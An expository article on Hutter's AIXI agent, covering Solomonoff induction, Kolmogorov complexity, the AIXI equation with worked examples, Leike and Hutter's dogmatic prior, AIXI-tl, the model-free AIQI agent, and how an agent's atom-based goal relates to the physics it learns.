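# AIXI, Bayesian updating over Turing machines, and goals stated in terms of atoms

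## Programs as hypotheses and Bayes' rule over them

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 as a mathematical definition of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. The agent starts with every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, updates its confidence in each as evidence arrives, and uses those updated beliefs to choose its actions. Because the definition is exact, AI safety researchers can use it to ask what an extremely capable learner would do with a given goal.

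Suppose a programmer tells such an agent to make as much diamond as possible, and defines diamond as carbon atoms each bound to four other carbon atoms. The agent studies the world and learns that atoms are not basic, and its best physics now describes the world in terms of fields, or something stranger. It is then unclear what the agent should count as diamond.

An ontology is the set of kinds of things and states that make up a model of the world, such as atoms or quantum fields. A utility function assigns each outcome a number, which the agent tries to make as high as possible on average. In the diamond case, the utility function uses one ontology and the agent's best model has come to use another. How the agent could arrive at that model depends on what its hypotheses are and how it weighs them. AIXI takes both from a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s, and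 adds a rule for choosing the action with the highest expected reward. Solomonoff's theory has no actions or goals and deals only with predicting the next bit in a sequence.

### Turing machines and the length of a program

A theory of learning needs a class of hypotheses wide enough to contain the truth. Soares (2015) notes in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* that reality looked Newtonian to scientists of earlier centuries, and that a theory of ideal learning should not assume present-day physics either. Solomonoff included every hypothesis that a computer could run.

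The model of a computer here is the Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936. It has an unlimited tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time before moving to a neighbouring cell, and a finite table of rules that determines each step from the machine's current state and the symbol under the head. According to the Church-Turing thesis, some Turing machine can compute anything that a person could compute by following a fixed procedure. This covers nearly every scientific theory, since scientists state their laws as precise rules. Quantum mechanics is harder to fit because it involves chance events, but *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) handles them by giving the machine random bits.

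A universal Turing machine can simulate any other Turing machine, given a coded description of that machine at the start of its input. The hypotheses can therefore all be programs for one fixed universal machine, U. Each program prints a sequence of bits, which may or may not match the bits the agent observes.

Program length serves as the measure of simplicity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U print x. A string of a thousand 9s has low complexity because a one-line loop prints it, while a thousand random digits almost always need a program that spells them out. The measure is named after the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, although Solomonoff had it earlier; according to the obituary *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, he introduced it as an auxiliary concept while developing his probabilities. No algorithm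 can compute K for every string, because some short programs keep running without printing anything, and no general method can determine whether one of them will eventually print the string.

Solomonoff's scheme gives a program of n bits the weight 2⁻ⁿ. If every string of bits were a program, the total weight would be infinite, because the 2ⁿ strings of each length n would together weigh 1. The usual remedy is to write programs so that none is the beginning of another. For example, if 10 is a program, then 101 and 1001 are not. Suppose U is fed the results of endless tosses of a fair coin. The chance that the tosses begin with a particular n-bit program is 2⁻ⁿ, and they can't begin with two different programs, since the shorter would then be the beginning of the longer. The weights are therefore the chances of events that exclude one another, so they sum to at most 1, a result known as Kraft's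 inequality.

### The Solomonoff prior and the update

Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, assigned probabilities to sequences on the basis of the lengths of the inputs that a universal machine needs in order to produce them. In present notation the probability of observing a sequence that begins with x is

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where the sum runs over the programs p whose output begins with x, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. (If a program does the same thing whatever one appends to it, only the shortest version counts.) The probability that the next bit is 1 is then M(x1) divided by M(x). The starting weights over programs are the Solomonoff prior.

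*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* derives the preference for short programs by starting with all strings of some large length L and giving each the same weight, 2⁻ᴸ. A program of n bits that ignores whatever follows it is the beginning of 2ᴸ⁻ⁿ of these strings, and their weights add up to 2⁻ⁿ. Shorter programs therefore get more weight because more strings begin with them. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, connects the scheme with two old maxims. Epicurus taught that one should keep every hypothesis that fits the evidence, and William of Ockham that one should prefer the simplest.

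Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior, which is the set of weights after the evidence has come in. For a hypothesis h and observations x,

$$P(h \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(x \mid h')\,P(h')}$$

The numerator multiplies the prior weight of h by the probability of the observations x if h is true. The denominator adds the same product for all the hypotheses, so the new weights sum to 1. When the hypotheses are deterministic programs, the probability of x given a program is either 1 or 0. Soares describes the rule in this case as a process of removal in which, after each observation, the agent strikes out the machines that did not print the observed bit and predicts with the rest.

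A small case with only three programs shows the arithmetic.

| Length of program | Output begins | Prior weight | Share at the start | Share after 01 | Share after 011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 000 | 1/8 | 32/41 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 bits | 010 | 1/32 | 8/41 | 8/9 | 0 |
| 8 bits | 011 | 1/256 | 1/41 | 1/9 | 1 |

A first bit of 0 leaves the weights unchanged, since all three programs print it. A second bit of 1 eliminates the 3-bit program. The 5-bit and 8-bit programs now share all the weight in the ratio 8 to 1, because the 5-bit program is three bits shorter, and the agent expects a 0 next with probability 8/9. A third bit of 1 eliminates the 5-bit program, leaving only the 8-bit one. As long as two programs both match the data, the ratio of their weights depends only on their lengths.

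The predictions after 01 are probabilities even though each program outputs a definite next bit. The hypotheses can therefore be either deterministic programs or computable probability distributions, each with weight 2 to the power of minus its complexity, and the two versions agree up to a constant factor. Evidence against a hypothesis eliminates a deterministic program at once but usually only reduces a distribution's share.

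A well-known gap in Bayes' rule is that it makes no provision for a theory that somebody thinks of only after seeing the data. Including all programs in the class from the start closes this gap, at least in principle. The 8-bit program in the example held 1/41 of the weight before the first observation, so the agent did not have to invent it later. A theory that accounts for the data by storing them gains nothing, since it must be about as long as the shortest description of the data and therefore starts with a tiny weight. The *Treatise* compares this with the epicycles that ancient astronomers added to their model to preserve perfectly circular motion, until Copernicus offered a simpler model. Like the 8-bit program, a physics without atoms has some weight from the start if it is computable, and its share grows once the shorter atomic theories fail to match what the agent observes.

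### How good the predictions become

Solomonoff proved the central result in 1978. Let μ be the true source, which gives the actual probability of each bit given the bits before it, and suppose that μ is computable. At each step, take the squared difference between the probabilities that M and μ give to the next bit. The expected sum of these squares over infinitely many steps is less than K(μ) ln 2 plus a constant. The sum can be finite only if its terms shrink towards zero, so M's predictions converge on the true probabilities.

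The reason is easy to show for a source without randomness. Suppose that a program of n bits prints the true sequence. Evidence never eliminates this program, so M gives every opening stretch of the sequence a probability of at least 2⁻ⁿ. The product of the probabilities that the agent gave to the successive bits is therefore also at least 2⁻ⁿ. It follows that the amounts by which these probabilities fall short of 1 add up to at most n ln 2, or about 0.69n. In the example, where the 8-bit program was the true one, the shortfalls are 32/41 for the second bit and 8/9 for the third, which total about 1.67 against a limit of 5.5. The thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the corresponding limit on the number of wrong guesses as about 1.4 times the length of the program in bits. An 8-bit program therefore allows eleven wrong guesses, and the agent in the example makes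 two.

These limits are small for a predictor that starts out knowing nothing, but they hold only if the true source is computable and the predictor uses the exact M, which no computer can calculate. An algorithm can at best approximate M(x) from below, by running more and more programs for longer and longer and adding a program's weight whenever its output begins with x. The total approaches M(x), but nobody can tell how far below M(x) it still is.

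Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, work out how much of the guarantee still holds when the predictor is only approximate. They consider a predictor whose expected log loss, on data drawn from the universal mixture itself, exceeds the best possible by at most η bits. On a particular source μ, the total squared error of such a predictor can be as large as the order of K(μ) + η2^K(μ), and they prove that for infinitely many sources no better bound is possible. They construct a predictor whose predictions are made worse only after an opening stretch of data that is very improbable under the mixture but certain under μ. The errors therefore add little to the average loss but occur every time the source is μ. With η at a hundredth of a bit, a source of only 20 bits allows an extra error of about ten thousand, and the physics of the real world presumably needs far more than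 20 bits. Averaged over sources according to the prior, the extra error is only of the order of η, so an approximation can do well on average and still do very badly on one complex source.

### The choice of universal machine

The definition of M doesn't specify which universal machine to use, but Solomonoff proved an invariance theorem that limits how much the choice matters. For any two universal machines U and V, a program of some fixed length, c bits, lets U run programs written for V. Anything with an n-bit program on V therefore has a program of at most n + c bits on U, and the weights on the two machines differ by at most a constant factor, 2ᶜ in one direction and a corresponding constant in the other. On data from a computable source, both versions of M converge to the same predictions.

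Critics find this less reassuring than it sounds, because a constant can be very large. A translating program of 100 bits allows a factor of about 10³⁰. Another machine might also swap the lengths of the last two programs in the three-program example. After 01, the agent would then expect a 1 with probability 8/9, where before it expected a 0, even though the evidence and the updating rule are the same. Convergence guarantees that such disagreements eventually fade, but it gives no reason to trust one machine over another after any particular finite amount of data.

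The *Treatise* concedes that any string has complexity 1 on some universal machine. It therefore requires a "natural" machine, one without a built-in bias towards particular complicated strings, and suggests testing whether the machine has a short interpreter on some agreed reference machine. But there is no agreed reference machine, and the *Treatise* admits that picking the most natural one would be circular. In practice people use machines that resemble ordinary programming languages, which is sensible but relies on an intuitive sense of simplicity that the theory was supposed to replace.

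The appeal to convergence is also weaker for predictors that a computer could run. The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that for every computable predictor there is a computable sequence on which it never does better than chance. Each bit of that sequence is the opposite of the one the predictor favours after seeing the earlier bits. Two computable approximations to M can fail on different sequences, so they may never agree, however much data they receive. For the agent with the diamond goal, the choice of machine and approximation affects how much evidence it takes before a physics without atoms becomes more probable than an atomic one.

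### Programs that stop printing

Some programs print a few bits and then nothing more, either because they halt or because they keep computing without further output. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) explain in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that no algorithm can identify all of these programs in advance. They therefore have to stay in the mixture, which means the probabilities of the possible next bits can add up to less than 1.

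Suppose the example contains a fourth program, 4 bits long, which prints 01 and then nothing more. Its prior weight is 1/16. After the bits 01, it has 16/25 of the surviving weight, while the 5-bit and 8-bit programs have 8/25 and 1/25. The next bit is 0 with probability 8/25 and 1 with probability 1/25, and the remaining 16/25 is the probability that there is no next bit. Mathematicians call an assignment like this, in which the probabilities of the next bit may sum to less than 1, a semimeasure.

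One common fix is to ignore the silent programs and rescale, which restores 8/9 and 1/9. Wyeth and Hutter discuss two ways to interpret the missing weight instead. It may represent the chance that the sequence ends, which for an agent's stream of observations amounts to death, or it may represent ignorance about what comes next. They know of no strong argument that the missing weight tends to match a real chance of death. An agent with a utility function over whole histories has to choose between these interpretations, because under the first it must assign a value to histories that end early.

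## How AIXI chooses its actions

Solomonoff's predictor predicts a sequence that its guesses cannot affect. An agent's actions partly determine what it observes next, so its hypotheses have to cover how the world responds to each action, and it needs a rule for choosing. Decision theory already had a rule for an agent that knows the true probabilities, which is to take the action with the highest expected reward, including the rewards that good choices can bring later. In *Towards a universal theory of artificial intelligence based on algorithmic probability* (2000), Hutter replaced the true probabilities with a version of the Solomonoff prior and named the result AIXI. The book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005) worked out the mathematics at length. The textbook *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024) adds two decades of further results,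 including approximations that run on real computers.

### The equation

Time is divided into numbered cycles. In cycle k the agent takes an action aₖ, and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation oₖ and a reward rₖ. The observation might be a camera image. The reward is a number, and nonzero rewards may be rare. For example, a chess-playing agent could receive 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times. The actions and percepts so far make up the history. Each program now reads the agent's actions as input and prints percepts as output. It has to print each percept before it reads the next action, so that no percept depends on later actions.

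For an agent that lives for m cycles, Hutter writes the simplest version of AIXI in one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \left[r_k + \cdots + r_m\right] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last sum takes one possible course of events, from the first cycle to the last, and adds up the weights of all the programs q that print exactly those percepts given those actions. The percepts before cycle k have already happened, so a program that fails to reproduce them adds nothing to any possible future. This is how the formula carries out the elimination described in the previous section. Bayes' rule would also divide the surviving weights by their total, but Hutter can omit this step because dividing every action's value by the same number does not change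 which action has the highest value.

The square brackets hold the total reward from the present cycle to the last. Since rewards are part of the percepts, the agent can read this total directly off each possible future. (Wyeth and Hutter study agents that have some other utility function in this place.)

The rest of the formula alternates between maxima and sums, with one pair for each remaining cycle. The calculation starts at the final cycle, m. For every history that could lead up to that cycle, the agent calculates the average reward for each possible last action, taken over the possible last percepts, and keeps the highest. This gives every history of m − 1 cycles a value. The agent uses these values to repeat the procedure one cycle earlier, and continues back to the present, where "arg max" selects the best action instead of its value. Chess programs search in a similar way, but they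 assume the opponent will make the reply that is worst for them, whereas AIXI takes an average. If all the maxima came before the sums, the agent would have to commit to a fixed list of actions and could not adjust to what it learned along the way.

This search grows very quickly the further ahead it looks. With two actions and four possible percepts, looking ahead ten cycles means considering more than a billion histories.

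The lifetime m is the agent's horizon, and someone has to choose it. Many later versions have no last cycle and multiply each reward by a discount factor that shrinks with time, so that an endless series of rewards still has a finite total. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, points out that there is no uniquely correct way to weigh near rewards against distant ones when a task has no end. Without a horizon or a discount, an immortal agent could put off rewarding work again and again without lowering its total reward.

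### A two-step example

Suppose only two programs, A and B, are consistent with the evidence, and A is three bits shorter. Their weights are 8/9 and 1/9, the same as for the two programs consistent with the bits 01 in the earlier example. The agent can go left or right, and the programs predict different rewards for going right.

| Program | Weight | Reward for left | Reward for right |
|---|---|---|---|
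| A | 8/9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| B | 1/9 | 0.5 | 1 |

With one cycle left, going left gives a certain reward of 0.5. Going right gives an expected reward of 8/9 × 0.4 + 1/9 × 1, or about 0.467, so AIXI goes left.

With two cycles left, the agent has to consider what it will know in the second. If it goes left first, it receives 0.5 under either program and learns nothing. It then faces the one-cycle problem again and goes left for another 0.5, for a total of 1.0. If it goes right first, it expects only 0.467 in the first cycle, but it learns from the reward which program is correct. With probability 8/9 the reward is 0.4, which eliminates B, and the agent goes left for 0.5. With probability 1/9 the reward is 1, which eliminates A, and the agent goes right again for another 1. The expected reward in the second cycle is therefore 8/9 × 0.5 + 1/9 × 1, or about 0.556. This brings the expected total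 to 1.022, which is more than 1.0, so AIXI goes right first.

The agent gives up 0.033 in the first cycle to gain 0.056 in the second. The formula has no separate reward for curiosity, so the experiment follows from planning alone. Some practical learning systems get an extra reward for anything novel, including surprises that are of no use. As Genewein and colleagues note, AIXI explores only where it expects the information to raise its later rewards, and it stops once it is sufficiently certain.

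How much AIXI explores depends on the prior. If B were one bit longer, the weights would be 16/17 and 1/17, going right first would be worth only 0.965, and the agent would go left both times. In this example, trying right is worthwhile only if the number of remaining cycles is more than a fifth of the odds against B. At odds of 16 to 1 the agent needs four cycles, and each further bit in B's length doubles the odds. If B were ten bits longer than in the table, the agent would need 1,639 cycles, and with fewer it would always go left. Both programs predict the same reward for going left, so their weights would never change and the agent would not discover B even if B were true.

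The prior affects how much evidence an agent needs to accept a physics without atoms. If the agent chooses its own actions, the prior also affects whether it ever gets that evidence, because the agent performs the decisive experiment only if the expected benefit to its goal at least offsets the expected loss from performing it.

### Pareto optimality and the Legg-Hutter measure

No agent can do best in every environment. Hutter (2003) shows this in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* with two environments in which the first action determines all later rewards. In one, action 0 leads to a reward of 1 forever and action 1 to a reward of 0 forever; in the other, the rewards are swapped. Whichever action an agent picks first, it will be stuck with a reward of 0 in one of the environments, whereas a predictor that guesses the first bit wrong loses only that bit.

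Theorems about AIXI therefore use weaker standards, such as Pareto optimality. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every history, and it is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in all environments and better in at least one. Hutter proved that AIXI meets this standard.

Another standard is the average over environments. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007 to measure the intelligence of a policy π by

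$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu V_\nu^\pi$$

where ν runs over all computable environments, w_ν is the prior weight of ν, and V is the total reward that π can expect in ν, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A policy gets a high score if it earns a lot of reward in a wide range of environments, with simple environments counting most. AIXI gets the highest possible score on this Legg-Hutter measure. That takes little proving, since AIXI is the policy that maximizes this very average.

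In 2003, Hutter hoped that no program could learn to solve problems significantly faster than AIXI. He argued for this claim, but no proof followed.

Leike and Hutter (2015) then found, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, that every policy is Pareto optimal when the class contains all computable environments. If a rival policy differs from a policy π, the two choose different actions at some point in some history. Some computable environment leads to exactly that point, then gives a reward of 1 forever to an agent that acts as π does and 0 forever to any other. The rival does worse than π in this environment, so it can't be at least as good as π in every environment. The argument works even for a policy of never doing anything, so Pareto optimality does not distinguish AIXI from an agent that does nothing.

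The Legg-Hutter measure does tell policies apart, but its weights come from a particular universal machine.

### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter show how much AIXI's behaviour depends on the choice of universal Turing machine by constructing a bad prior. They start with an ordinary universal mixture, ξ, which combines all computable environments. They then choose any computable policy π, such as always going left, and define an environment ν that enforces it. As long as the agent follows π, ν produces percepts with the same probabilities as ξ. The first time the agent departs from π, the reward drops to 0 for ever.

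The new prior gives ν a weight of 1/2 and ξ a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small positive number. Every computable environment still has some weight, so the prior is still universal. While the agent follows π, the two components predict the same percepts, so no observation can shift weight from one to the other. Scaled to sum to 1, their weights stay at 1/(1 + ε) and ε/(1 + ε).

With ε at 0.01, the agent is 99 per cent sure that any departure from π means a reward of 0 for ever. Departing is therefore worth less than 0.01 to it, even if the remaining one per cent of its belief is that departing earns the maximum reward of 1. The agent keeps following π as long as the reward it expects from doing so, according to ξ, is more than 0.01.

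Leike and Hutter call this the dogmatic prior, because the threat of punishment holds the agent to an arbitrary doctrine. If the agent's expected future reward under π ever falls below ε, it may deviate from π, because punishment would then take little away from it. But ε can be arbitrarily small, so the prior can hold the agent to π forever if the expected future reward under π never falls below some fixed positive level. Suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and π gets every third bit right. AIXI with the dogmatic prior for π also gets a third of the bits right, while random guessing would get about half. Given a row of slot machines, AIXI with such a prior can keep playing the first one that pays anything and never switch to another.

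Changing the universal machine adds at most a constant number of prediction errors, because a predictor sees the next bit whatever it guessed. An agent, however, sees only the consequences of the actions it takes. The dogmatic agent never takes the one action whose outcome would refute ν, so it never corrects its initial error. Therefore, no general invariance theorem can hold for AIXI.

Leike and Hutter agree with the obvious objection that such a machine is an unnatural choice, but it is hard to say why. The previous section's test, a short interpreter, helps little. Running an ordinary program on the dogmatic machine takes only about −log₂ ε extra bits, which is 7 bits when ε is 0.01. In the other direction, the interpreter has to contain little more than descriptions of the ordinary machine, ε and π. A policy such as always going left has a very short description, so a machine that enforces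 it can come close to passing the test.

Leike and Hutter's other bad prior applies to an agent with a finite lifetime of m cycles. It uses a machine whose programs all begin with m bits that scramble the agent's actions. Averaged over all the ways of scrambling, the percepts don't depend on the actions, so every policy is equally good. This prior is easier to dismiss because its machine has no programs shorter than m bits, which is a clear sign that something is wrong with the machine.

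These results limit what "optimal" can mean. AIXI earns the highest expected reward according to its own prior, but so does any agent that maximizes expected reward under its own prior. Under a different prior, AIXI's score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. Any computable policy, including doing nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the highest possible under some universal prior. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

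Hutter had already offered a defence in the 2003 article, suggesting that one might regard AIXI as optimal by construction. Statisticians take this approach to the problem of a gambler facing slot machines with unknown odds. They assume that all odds are equally likely at the start, find the strategy with the highest expected winnings, and widely accept it as optimal. The comparison is fair, but the gambler's strategy is accepted because most people find its starting assumption reasonable, and nobody has yet identified a universal machine that deserves the same trust.

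Even with a bad prior, AIXI's estimate of the reward that its own behaviour will bring converges to the true value, but its estimates for actions it never takes may stay wrong. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp (2013) addresses this by adding periods of exploration, and its average performance approaches the optimum whichever universal machine is used. Leike and Hutter doubt that this is a good standard either, because BayesExp has to take exploratory actions even when it expects them to be dangerous or to lose it a great deal of reward. An agent can also meet the standard by falling into a trap it can't escape, since even the best policy earns little there.

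*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still describes AIXI as a theoretical gold standard for a single learning agent because AIXI considers such a wide class of hypotheses. The paper gives the dogmatic prior as a notable case in which AIXI fails to become optimal.

### Why no computer can run AIXI

If the lifetime and the sets of actions and percepts are finite, the maxima and averages in the formula involve a finite number of histories. The number is enormous, but a fast enough computer could handle it. Even that computer could only approximate the sum over programs from below, as with Solomonoff's predictor.

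If rewards are never negative, the estimated value of every action rises towards its true value as the computation goes on. Moving left may have the higher estimate after a year of computing, and moving right may overtake it later when a slow program finally produces output. Unless two actions are tied for the best value, the computation eventually settles on the best action, but no general method can tell when this has happened. Hutter therefore describes AIXI's actions as limit-computable.

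AIXI-tl is a version of AIXI with limited computation, which Hutter introduced in the same paper. It considers only programs of at most l bits and runs each for at most t steps per cycle. Unlike AIXI's programs, which are environments, these are policies, and each outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will earn. To avoid choosing a bad program that overestimates its reward, AIXI-tl first searches for formal proofs that a program never does so, and discards every program for which it finds no proof. In each cycle it then runs the remaining programs and takes the action proposed by the one with the highest estimate.

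According to Hutter, AIXI-tl is effectively more intelligent than any other agent within the same limits of time and length. The qualifier "effectively" is needed because the comparison gives no credit to a program that acts very well but can't be proved to estimate its rewards soundly.

AIXI-tl needs computing time on the order of t × 2ˡ per cycle, since it has about 2ˡ programs to run. There are about 10³⁰ programs of 100 bits, which is only about the length of a dozen letters of text. Hutter therefore calls AIXI-tl intractable as well.

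Programs that can be run in practice approximate AIXI much more loosely. The most powerful one in Hutter's 2012 survey was MC-AIXI-CTW, which samples possible futures instead of considering all of them as AIXI would. It also replaces the set of all programs with an efficient mixture of models that predict the next percept from a limited stretch of recent history. It learned noughts and crosses, Pacman and a simplified form of poker by trial and error, without being told the rules. This class of models can capture the regularities of a small game, but it is much too narrow to include rival theories of physics.

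### AIXI as an upper limit

Researchers now use AIXI mainly as a reference point. *From AGI to ASI* places AI systems on a continuous scale of intelligence taken from the Legg-Hutter measure. On this scale, artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that roughly matches the median human on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a system that outperforms large groups of experts in virtually every field. As a rough threshold for ASI, the report suggests tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years. AIXI is the upper end of the scale, which increasingly powerful systems could approach but never reach.

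AIXI is a learning procedure, so Genewein and colleagues would compare a trained language model only with an AIXI that had received the same training data. Even then, a specialized system might do better than AIXI on a narrow set of tests. AIXI's advantage is guaranteed only as the range of tasks grows towards the full class of computable ones. Genewein and colleagues also concede that an average over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for a system that has to be useful in this one, and that the choice of universal machine may matter in practice.

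Leike and Hutter's results matter less for this use of AIXI than for ranking actual systems by their scores. Genewein and colleagues do not apply the score literally. They use AIXI to mark the far end of a scale, and the scale is still useful if the exact position of that end is somewhat uncertain. The uncertainty is serious when ranking two actual systems, because changing the reference Turing machine could reverse their order.

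### A universal agent without a model of the environment

AIXI plans with explicit models of its environment, as did every other agent with comparable guarantees until recently. Many practical learning systems have no such model and learn directly which actions lead to high rewards. Kim and Lee (2026) give this approach a theoretical counterpart in *A Model-Free Universal AI*. Their agent, AIQI, uses a mixture over predictors of the return rather than over environments. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards over the next H cycles. Given a history and a possible action, each predictor assigns a probability to each possible return. AIQI combines the predictors by Bayes' rule and usually takes the action with the highest expected return, but with a small fixed probability it picks an action at random.

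The agent learns the return from an action only H cycles later, so it can't add each return to its data right away. Kim and Lee solve this by recording returns at regular intervals of at least H cycles and keeping a separate mixture of predictors for each possible starting point of the interval. The agent then already has all the returns it needs, whichever mixture it consults.

Kim and Lee prove that, for any tolerance ε and with suitable settings, AIQI's expected reward eventually stays within ε of the best possible from the history it has reached. AIXI has no such guarantee. In 2011 Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy can meet this standard in all computable environments if ε is less than 1/4. AIQI can meet it because it sometimes acts at random. If the two-step example were repeated over a long life, AIQI would occasionally go right, however small the weight of B,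 and would eventually discover that B was true.

The proof requires the class of predictors to include one that gives the true probabilities of AIQI's own returns, a condition game theorists call a grain of truth. Those returns depend on how AIQI behaves, and its behaviour depends on the predictors, so the condition is circular. Kim and Lee satisfy it with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that can answer questions about programs that themselves consult the device. Like AIXI, AIQI is therefore not a practical algorithm, although Kim and Lee ran experiments with a computable approximation.

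Random exploration can do irreversible harm. In Hutter's pair of environments, a random first action has a one-half chance of leaving the agent with a reward of 0 forever. AIQI's guarantee still holds afterwards, because it compares AIQI with the best policy from the history already reached, and that policy also earns 0.

AIXI and AIQI also differ in what they can learn from a record of another agent's behaviour. AIQI learns what returns followed when that agent was choosing, so it picks the actions that would be best if that agent took over again afterwards. AIXI learns a model of the environment from the same record and can use it to plan its own actions. Hutter proved that AIXI learns to act optimally from such a record in classes of environments where some policy can do so. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI sometimes fails to do so in such classes.

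Kim and Lee suggest that AIQI may help show which parts of the theory matter for safety. For a goal such as diamond, the relevant difference is what the hypotheses output. A return predictor might simulate a whole world while calculating, but it outputs only the expected reward. AIQI can therefore come close to the highest possible reward without an explicit world description that a programmer could search for carbon atoms.

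## What AIXI's beliefs say about the world and about itself

The agent tests its hypotheses only by comparing each program's output with the percepts AIXI receives. A program may produce that output by simulating planets, atoms and cameras, or by steps that don't resemble known physics. If two programs print the same percepts, Bayes' rule leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. This limits what AIXI can learn about the world, and a related limit applies to what it can learn about itself.

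### Programs with the same output

Suppose that programs P and Q print the same percepts as each other for every possible sequence of actions, and that P is ten bits shorter. P starts with 1,024 times the weight of Q. Any percept that rules out P also rules out Q, so no experiment can change this ratio as long as the two programs fit the agent's percepts.

In physics, for example, an astronomer can calculate a planet's orbit step by step from the force on the planet at each moment, or use a principle that selects the whole path at once from all the paths the planet might have taken. Both methods give the same orbit, and programs based on them could print the same telescope images, but the methods suggest different explanations of why the planet moves as it does.

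Two programs can also predict the same observations while simulating different objects. For example, one program might simulate a block of diamond inside a sealed vault whose contents never affect anything outside it, while another simulates the vault as empty. The agent may put far more weight on the second program, but only because it is shorter, and a different universal machine could make the first one shorter.

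Programs whose predictions have matched only so far, such as A and B in the two-step example, are less of a problem, because a single move to the right would distinguish them. No action can distinguish P from Q, because their predictions match for every action.

If AIXI's hypotheses are probability distributions, each hypothesis gives every possible next percept a probability, given the history and the next action. Programs that compute the same probabilities represent the same hypothesis, however they work internally, even if only some of them simulate a diamond. AIXI can therefore predict about as well without the programs' internal models of the world.

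### Prediction devices or descriptions of reality

Solomonoff's theory is about predicting sequences. On a cautious reading, a program's weight shows only how far to rely on its next output, not how probable it is that the world contains whatever the program simulates. Philosophers of science call this attitude instrumentalism. Realists instead hold that a very successful theory is probably at least roughly true, including its claims about things nobody can observe directly, such as electrons.

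Instrumentalists can point out that a program doesn't fix what its symbols refer to. The same multiplication gives a force from a mass and an acceleration, or an electrical power from a voltage and a current. Physics students can't learn which quantity is which from the equation alone, so they learn it from teachers and laboratories. A programmer may call a variable MASS, but the name only helps human readers, and the program would run just as well with a meaningless one. AIXI's programs are strings of bits without even these labels.

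Realists can reply that scientists, like AIXI, have only their observations and choose between theories by predictive success and simplicity. If that entitles scientists to believe in electrons, a program that does best by the same standard deserves similar trust.

A second argument for realism comes from compression. Suppose the agent has taken a thousand photographs of a room from different angles. A program that stores the layout of the furniture and calculates each view is much shorter than one that stores a thousand pictures, and it predicts the next photograph. When an agent can move around and collect varied percepts, the short programs that fit those percepts will often contain something that corresponds to the objects around it. Soares finds it plausible that any detailed model of the real world has parts that roughly correspond to atoms.

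The compression argument works well for furniture, and probably for atoms, because both affect many percepts in systematic ways. It does not apply to the sealed vault. It also does not explain how to find the relevant part of a program, and two short programs might represent the same atoms very differently.

Each of AIXI's hypotheses is a program whose output must match the agent's percepts from the beginning, so even a perfect description of the universe isn't enough. A very short program can print every possible string of bits, one after another. The agent's percepts are sure to appear somewhere in the output, but the program is useless for predicting them because the output doesn't start with them. Similarly, a program that simulates a universe has to select one stream of percepts from the simulation. If the universe contains 10³⁰ places where the agent's camera might be, specifying the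 right one takes about 100 bits.

According to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a measurement occurs in some branch of the universe. Some supporters argue that Solomonoff's prior favours this interpretation, because a program that simulates such a universe needs no extra rule to select one result. Critics answer that the program then needs extra bits to specify which branch's observations to print. If they are right, the program with the simplest universe need not be the shortest program that prints the agent's percepts. Solomonoff's prior gives more weight to shorter programs, whereas a realist who calls a theory simple usually means that the universe it describes is simple.

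The part of a program that selects the percepts is a bridge rule, which maps events in the modelled world to the agent's percepts. A realist reading of AIXI therefore requires dividing each program into a world and a bridge rule. The formula doesn't make this division, and there may be several ways to divide the same program.

### A change of theory

AIXI can still learn new physics. Let A be a program for an atomic theory in which atoms never change, and N a program for nuclear physics, in which atoms have parts and one element can turn into another. If N is 100 bits longer than A, its prior odds relative to A are 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or less than one in 10³⁰.

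The agent now runs experiments with two possible results, such as testing whether a particular mineral will darken a covered photographic plate. N predicts each result with certainty, and A gives each possible result a probability of 1/2. Each time N's prediction is correct, Bayes' rule multiplies N's weight by 1 and A's weight by 1/2, so the odds in favour of N double.

| Results so far | Odds of N against A | N's share of their combined weight |
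|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | about 8 × 10⁻³¹ |
| 80 | 2⁻²⁰ | about one in a million |
| 90 | 2⁻¹⁰ | 0.1 per cent |
| 100 | 1 | 50 per cent |
| 110 | 2¹⁰ | 99.9 per cent |
| 120 | 2²⁰ | 99.9999 per cent |

The two theories are equally probable after 100 results, and after 120 N is about a million times more probable. Each result multiplies the odds by the same factor, but the agent's opinion seems to change suddenly because N's share rises from 0.1 per cent to 99.9 per cent within twenty results. The agent's predictions change more gradually. When the theories are equally probable, it assigns a probability of 3/4 to the result N predicts, halfway between the probabilities the two theories assign.

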